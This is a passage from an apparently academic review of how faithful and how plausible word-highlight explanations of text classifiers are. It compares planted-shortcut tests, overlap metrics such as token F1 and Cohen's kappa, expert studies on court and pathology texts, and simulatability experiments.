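The ranking of the methods nearly reverses between the two models. Gradient times input is perfect on the LSTM's single tokens and poor on BERT, while the size of the gradient is almost perfect on BERT and misses half the tokens in the LSTM's two-token shortcuts. A method that finds a simple shortcut may still miss a harder one. On the longer IMDB reviews, gradient times input fell from 1.00 for the LSTM's single tokens to 0.35 for the context rule. Even averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of measuring its length lowers the score on single tokens from 0.99 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative components cancel.

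Bastings and colleagues did not test relevance propagation. The failure of gradient times input on BERT is weak evidence about it, because layer normalisation distorts gradient times input and the special propagation rules were designed to prevent this. The success of the gradient's size is a stronger reason for caution, since it also matched AttnLRP on BERT in the agreement test. However, the gradient's size has no sign, so it cannot show whether a word counts for or against a class.

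The checks are also weaker for two tokens than for one. In the ordered-pair test, a model that used the first invented token but not the second would still be 100% accurate. Bastings and colleagues discourage this by inserting single tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels, but neither check would reveal it if it happened. For such a model, a method that finds only one of the two tokens might be right. But other methods rank both tokens at the top for the same models, so reliance on one token is probably not the main reason for the low scores.

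Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, plant a shortcut much like Dana Whitlock's name. They insert one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, in only 0.3% of the training data, and train GPT-2 on the result. Replacing the original actor's name with the "negative" one lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. Using the "positive" name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. The names therefore have a known effect but don't decide every case, as one would expect of a real shortcut.

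Eshuijs and colleagues then compared the scores that each method gave to a planted name and to a random name in the same review. LIME and their own method both separated the two names better than integrated gradients did. Their method adds up what selected attention heads contribute directly to the difference between the labels. They did not test relevance propagation either.

### Finding a shortcut without knowing it

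In all these tests the researcher knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations for users who do not. They added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the signal only if adding it to other images made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class.

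Several gradient methods located the tag or the stripes when the image contained them and the user knew to look for them. They were less effective at locating the blur. On images without the signal, the explanations did not reliably indicate that the model was defective. The methods also highlighted a signal in models that did not rely on it.

A high score on planted tokens therefore shows only that a method can confirm a suspicion about a particular word. A user without a suspicion has to come across a text that contains the shortcut and then recognise it among the other highlighted words. An actor's name in a film review is harder to recognise as a shortcut than an invented token, which would stand out in any text.

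### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, search for shortcuts that are already in the data. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The program keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, another language model edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, and the program measures the change in the classifier's probability. In an audit of 100 such edits, 94 kept the correct label.

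They applied this to MNLI, where a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Of the ten patterns the program selected, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. The table shows six of the ten patterns and how much the probability of the associated label changes, on average, when an edit removes the pattern.

| Pattern | Label | Change (points) | Used by | What a highlight could mark |
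|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared by both sentences | Entailment | −15.0 | Both | The words, but not that they match |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | −11.1 | Both | No particular word |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in exactly one sentence | Contradiction | −8.6 | Both | The word, but not its absence from the other sentence |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | −7.9 | Both | The word |
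| "And", "but" or "however" in the first sentence, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | −6.7 | BERT | Both words, but not that they act together |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | −7.4 | Neither | Both words, but not that they act together |

The last pattern has the strongest association with its label in the data, yet it failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation. But the average change of −7.4 is larger than the change for some patterns that passed, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions. The test may have had too few examples to detect an effect.

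On film reviews, the selected patterns were lists of sentiment words such as "superb" or "stupid", and the program classed every list it could test as unused by BERT. BERT may still respond to "superb", because the edits had to keep a positive review positive and so left other praise in place or added new praise, such as "excellent".

The edits are also an imperfect answer key because they can change more than the intended pattern, and when several patterns occur in one text, the editing model removes them together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each measured change as an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. Their search cannot find patterns that are hard to write as a line of code, such as style or topic.

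### What a highlight could show at all

Only one of the ten MNLI patterns, a negation in the second sentence, depends on single words. The other nine depend on combinations, overlap or length. For example, a classifier that counts shared words will predict that "The lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "The judge thanked the lawyer". A highlight on "judge", "thanked" and "lawyer" would be faithful, but a reader would probably conclude that the classifier had compared the sentences' meanings. Highlights have the same problem with the ordered-pair shortcut, since they can mark both tokens without showing that their order decides the label.

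Bastings and colleagues chose shortcuts made of particular words partly for this reason, and they acknowledge that such scores don't show a model's logic or how its inputs interact. Their test measures how well a method finds the kind of evidence that highlighting words can show.

Text length is the hardest case. In logistic regression, length can have its own term in the sum, such as the 2.93 in the review of the "hokey" film. BERT has no separate term for length, so relevance propagation will highlight some words even if the classifier responded mainly to the number of words.

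## Plausibility: agreement with people and use by them

A highlight can pass every test of faithfulness and still be useless to its reader. To study usefulness, researchers compare highlights with words that people have marked, or check what readers learn from the highlights.

### Measuring overlap

Suppose an annotator justifies the label "positive" for the ten-word film review by marking "The acting is superb". Precision is the share of a method's highlighted words that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the annotator's words that the method highlighted. Token F1 combines the two:

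$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

DeYoung and colleagues also compare whole passages by intersection over union, which is the number of tokens that two passages share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They count a result above 0.5 as a match. The span F1 reported for MaRC is based on the same ratio.

| Highlight | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Best intersection over union | Kappa |
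|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting is superb | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| is superb, plot | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| superb | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| the whole sentence | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Only the first highlight contains a match. "Is superb" narrowly misses, because it covers exactly half of the annotator's passage.

Highlighting the whole sentence gets the same token F1 as highlighting "is", "superb" and "plot", although it takes no knowledge of the review. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, therefore prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

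$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which the method and the annotator agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each marked as many words as it actually did, but at random. When the method marks the whole sentence, both are 0.4, so kappa is zero.

People don't reproduce each other's highlights exactly either. In the datasets that DeYoung and colleagues collected, human agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.62 for BoolQ to 0.85 for FEVER. The BoolQ figure is probably too high, because it compares each annotator with a majority that apparently includes the annotator's own vote. Brandl and Eberle had three people mark evidence for and against claims about climate change, and the average kappa between them was 0.36. A method that scores 0.3 is therefore close to human agreement on the climate claims and far below it on FEVER.

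### What high and low overlap mean

An annotator marks the same words whichever classifier is under study. If one classifier relies on "superb" and another on Dana Whitlock's name, the explanations for both are still compared with the phrase the annotator marked, "The acting is superb". A program that ignored the classifier and highlighted words from a sentiment dictionary could score well in both cases. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects more generally that such measures test prior knowledge independent of the model. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, argues against calling overlap "accuracy" for a similar reason. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation method must also work for wrong predictions, where human reasons for the right label are the wrong standard.

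Low overlap with human annotations can mean that the classifier relies on a shortcut, a flaw that the highlight correctly shows. It can also mean that the explanation method missed the words the classifier used, or that another annotator would have marked different words. Annotators may also stop after marking one good reason, so a highlight on another equally good reason scores zero.

Overlap alone cannot distinguish these causes. Deletion tests or planted shortcuts can show whether the method finds what the classifier uses, and a second annotator can show how consistent human judgments are. If the method passes its test and the annotators agree, low overlap is good evidence that the classifier is using reasons people would not accept.

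### Legal experts on court decisions

Namazov and colleagues asked legal experts to judge rationales for decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. Their classifier, a version of BERT trained on legal text, predicts whether the court found a violation. They trained and tested it on 3,146 cases, half of them with violations, and it reached an F1 of 0.77. They extracted rationales with MaRC and with cuts chosen separately for each text.

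One expert read the facts of ten cases, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. This expert knew that the court had found a violation and marked the passages that supported that outcome. A second expert then read only the extracted passages. Each case had one set of passages from each method and one from the first expert, which made 30 sets in total. The second expert judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to infer one. Four legal experts had developed the guidelines on twelve pilot decisions.

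| Method | Sufficiency (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both of the expert's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |
| Text-specific cuts | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| Random selection | 0.25 | 0.45 | not judged |

For one case about a Moscow flat, the text-specific cuts produced 25 fragments, including "in moscow" and "m. paid rub". The expert called the fragments random words. The human rationales were shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 tokens against 5,183), but they consisted of whole paragraphs or long unbroken passages that kept the order of events.

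Ten cases judged by one expert are too few to rank the two methods. But in an earlier round, several experts voted on five cases, and the majority accepted only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of the 170 from text-specific cuts as supporting the outcome. MaRC's rationales scored high on faithfulness but were still not usable by a lawyer.

Namazov and colleagues also conclude that the classifier's reasons differ from those of legal experts. This conclusion is less certain, because the text-specific method could select passages as short as five tokens and may have split passages that the classifier used as a whole. Replacing the expert with a language model did not work well. The best of three models agreed with the expert's sufficiency judgements at a kappa of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71).

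### Human highlights as training data

If specialists mark the right reasons, training on their highlights might improve both a classifier and its explanations. Metzner and colleagues tested this on classifiers that sort cancer pathology reports by 69 primary cancer sites. To a training set of 87,252 reports, they added 96,679 human highlights, each as a separate short text. As a control, they added 96,679 more reports instead. They also trained classifiers on the highlights alone and on reports with the highlighted text removed. The second model in the table adds attention over phrases to the first.

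| Training data | Basic model: accuracy | Basic model: macro F1 | Phrase model: accuracy | Phrase model: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Reports and highlights | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Reports and more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |
| Highlights only | 0.801 | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.426 |
| Reports without the highlighted text | 0.881 | 0.553 | 0.900 | 0.579 |

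Adding highlights helped a little, but less than adding reports. Overall performance generally fell when Metzner and colleagues added only 100 to 1,000 highlights for each of ten common cancer sites. They recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal.

The last row is the most relevant to plausibility. Removing the passages that specialists had highlighted as decisive left the phrase model's accuracy unchanged. These passages make up only about 4% of a report, and the rest evidently contains enough information for most diagnoses. Macro F1 fell slightly, which suggests that the highlighted passages matter more for rare cancers.

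Metzner and colleagues measured how much the words with the largest attention weights overlapped with the words people had highlighted in 2,446 test reports. Training on both reports and highlights produced the greatest overlap, but training on more reports came close for one of the phrase model's two attention mechanisms. They acknowledge that attention weights are disputed as explanations, so the gain may mean only that attention moved to the words people mark. The same doubt applies to the earlier *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), which trained a classifier's attention on human rationales. Crowdworkers judged that this classifier's explanations supported its decisions better than those of a classifier without this training.

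### Relevance propagation and models' own highlights

Brandl and Eberle asked large language models which words led to their answers, using versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Mistral with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models judged the sentiment of film-review sentences, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles, and checked climate claims against sentences from Wikipedia. In the first two tasks, a model that answered correctly then had to mark the relevant words.

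Agreement with human highlights, measured by kappa, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on the English film-review sentences, but ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 on forced labour and from 0.12 to 0.24 on the climate claims. Within the forced-labour task, agreement was higher for excessive overtime, which is easy to identify from words such as "hours", than for abuse of vulnerability.

Brandl and Eberle then masked words and measured how much the correct answer's lead over the alternative shrank. They compared human highlights, the models' own highlights, relevance propagation and gradient times input on film-review and forced-labour data. Relevance propagation consistently found more influential words than gradient times input. But masking the models' own highlights caused the steepest early drop in the lead, and Brandl and Eberle conclude that these highlights identify the first few decisive words more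 faithfully.

This comparison favours the models' highlights. The words in a highlight are unranked, so Brandl and Eberle ordered them by searching for those whose removal caused the largest drop, which is what the test measures. For relevance propagation, they used the method's own ranking. When they masked the highlighted words in random order, the effect was smaller.

Relevance propagation often gave the most relevance to the marker at the start of the model's input, which no person would highlight. In the news articles it also favoured source labels, dates and names such as "Reuters" and "CNN". Highlighting the opening marker may be faithful, because the models need it for their internal processing, but it does little to explain why the answer was yes rather than no. Explaining the difference between the scores for yes and no would cancel any relevance that supports both equally.

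A model generates its own highlight as further output after the answer, so the highlight may not reflect how the model reached that answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that plausible reasons from a language model show that it can generate reasons, not that it can explain its decisions. It points out that people also give convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes experimenters have secretly altered.

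### Predicting what a model will do

An explanation that helps someone understand a model should also help them predict its outputs, a property researchers call simulatability. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes the standard experiment, in which people predict a model's outputs first without explanations and then with them. The improvement in their predictions measures the value of the explanations. This test is stricter than asking people whether they find a highlight convincing, because their predictions are checked against the model's actual output.

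Studies with people are expensive, so recent experiments often use language models to make the predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave GPT-5-mini a passage, a question and another model's answer, and asked it to predict that model's answer to a second question about the same passage. They tested 1,204 question pairs. Some explanations named the words or the sentence that had most influenced the first answer, according to a method that alters the input and records the effect. Others gave the answering model's own reasons, written either after the answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

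| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word or words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Single words were useless here, and adding them to the sentence made it less helpful. The test puts single words at a disadvantage, though, because a word that decided one question may be unrelated to the next. In sentiment classification, by contrast, knowing that a model relies on "superb" could help with many other reviews.

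Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage rather than about Llama in particular.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in text classification. They chose test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore score 0.5. Language models given only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Adding word attributions from LIME significantly but only slightly raised the scores of one predictor, Qwen 3.5. On IMDB, the predictors gave the correct label almost every time.

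Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1" prevents this, but an explanation can then do well just by revealing which name belongs to which label. One such explanation beat every other concept-based explanation in the test, although it contained no information about how the classifier works.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is more optimistic. It uses a model's predictions to estimate how useful explanations are to people, citing earlier evidence that such estimates correlate with usefulness to people. It trains its predictor on explanations instead of only showing them in a prompt, so the criticism by Poché and colleagues may not fully apply. But Hong and Roth also trained predictors this way, and the gains they measured from attributions agreed poorly with those measured using GPT-5-mini. Neither trained nor prompted predictors establish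 how much a highlight helps a person. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) reports that written explanations from the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often gave human readers an inaccurate idea of how the models behave.

### How readers misread highlights

Readers can misinterpret even a faithful highlight. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences each, with every word shaded in a stronger or weaker red. The participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The shades were random, so any influence of a word's length or meaning on the ratings had to come from the reader.

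Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 7,500 ratings to separate the effect of colour from other effects. Colour had by far the strongest influence, so the participants broadly understood the display. But they rated longer words as more important than shorter words of the same shade, up to a length of about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose during the experiment.

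Strongly positive and strongly negative words also got higher ratings than neutral ones. Schuff and colleagues suggest that readers partly rated what they themselves would consider important, which was not the question they were asked. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they saw no reason for it to matter. A reader who does this would underrate a correct highlight on Dana Whitlock's name and overrate one on "superb".

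The effect of word length also appeared in a German study about fact-checking with 25 participants and in a third study that used integrated gradients instead of random shades. The effect of sentiment did not reappear in the third study, so it is less certain. Replacing the shading with bars above the words removed the effect of length. Adjusting the colours to compensate for the predicted errors removed the drift over time but distorted the effect of length in a new way.

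### Should explanations agree with people?

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation has to be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, also includes plausibility among its goals, because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. The fragments in the legal study support this view, since nobody could contest a decision on the basis of "m. paid rub". Namazov and colleagues add that legal decisions must be properly justified, so it matters whether a lawyer would recognise a model's reasons. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) would give up some algorithmic detail for explanations that fit the user's context, but concedes that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being faithful or true.

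Jacovi and Goldberg object to pursuing plausibility and regard it as an ethical issue, because people who ask for an explanation want to understand how the model decided, not to be persuaded that it was right. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that whether to pursue plausibility depends on how the explanation will be used. A student learning to solve a problem needs an explanation that makes sense, while a doctor who accepts a convincing but false explanation of a diagnosis may harm a patient.

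The objection seems stronger for someone contesting a decision. Suppose a classifier rejects a benefit claim because of the applicant's postcode, but the explanation highlights a missed appointment. The applicant may prove that the appointment never existed and still lose, because it played no part in the decision. The applicant needs to know that the postcode caused the rejection, and a faithful explanation would highlight it even though it matches no acceptable reason for rejecting the claim.

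Overlap is therefore a reasonable standard for judging the classifier once other tests have shown that the highlights are faithful. Developers can then try to increase overlap by training the classifier to rely on better evidence. If they instead adjust the explanation method until its highlights look right, the classifier will go on using the postcode and the applicant will have no way to find out.
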